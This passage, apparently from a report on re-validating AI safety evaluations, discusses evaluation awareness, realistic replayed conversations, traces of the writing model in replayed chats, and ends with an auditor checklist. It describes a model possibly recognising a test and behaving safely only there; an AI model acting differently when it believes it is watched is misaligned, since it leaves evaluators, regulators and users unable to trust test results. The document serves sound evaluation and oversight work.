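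Developers have started to check for this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The check can show that a test looks artificial, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, as the report acknowledges.

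Realistic inputs solve part of the problem. OpenAI's replayed conversations looked almost as natural to GPT-5.2 as real ones. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between test recognition caused by the environment and test recognition caused by the task. An evaluator can fix an unconvincing environment, such as a company whose employees have never sent an email. But some of the most important tests involve high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models, so a model could infer that it may be in a test however convincing the details are.

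Replayed conversations can also carry traces of the model that wrote them. Li and colleagues found that all the models judged conversations written by Claude to be more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after they removed up to nine messages from the end of each conversation and had another model rewrite them. A developer who replays its own models' conversations largely avoids this problem, but an outsider who uses public chats from other models may not.

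An evaluator can run some of the core items in two versions, one that looks like an exam and one that looks like ordinary use, and report the difference in results at every re-validation. If nobody can build a believable version of ordinary use, the evaluator can conclude only that the model behaved safely in the test, and its behaviour in use remains unknown. Monitoring real conversations can then supply some of the missing evidence, at least for harms common enough to appear in them.

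### A checklist for judging a re-validation

This checklist is for a customer, auditor or regulator deciding whether to rely on a re-validation. If the evaluators can't say which system they tested or what they compared it with, the result can't show whether the system has changed. Other gaps limit what the result covers.

| Question | What an adequate re-validation provides |
|---|---|
| Which system did the evaluators test? | The exact snapshot, route, system prompt, filters, tools and settings, with the date |
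| Do people use the same system? | Evidence that links the tested version to the served one, on every route to the model |
| What has changed since the baseline? | A log of changes to the system, its users and the test |
| Do the test items match current use? | A comparison with recent conversations, and separate results for each important group of users |
| Does the test cover whole tasks? | Full-length conversations and agent runs with the current scaffolding |
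| Could the measurement have changed? | An anchor run or regraded old answers, with people checking some of the grades |
| Is the test large enough? | A confidence interval that stays on the safe side of the limit |
| What is the result compared with? | The original baseline and the best approved version, as well as the last one |
| What happened to the old items? | A separate score for the fixed core, a list of leaked and retired items, and old and new sets run on one snapshot |
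| Could the model recognise the test? | Results for test-like and realistic versions, or a statement that the gap is unknown |
| What did the evaluators leave out? | Counts of errors, retries and excluded cases, and a list of harms they didn't test |
| Who approved the new baseline? | A named person who isn't responsible for the release, with reasons for any loss they accepted |
| Could somebody repeat the evaluation? | An archive of the items, outputs, grader and old baselines |
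| What happens next? | The date of the next evaluation, the triggers for an earlier one, and the result that would lead to withdrawal |
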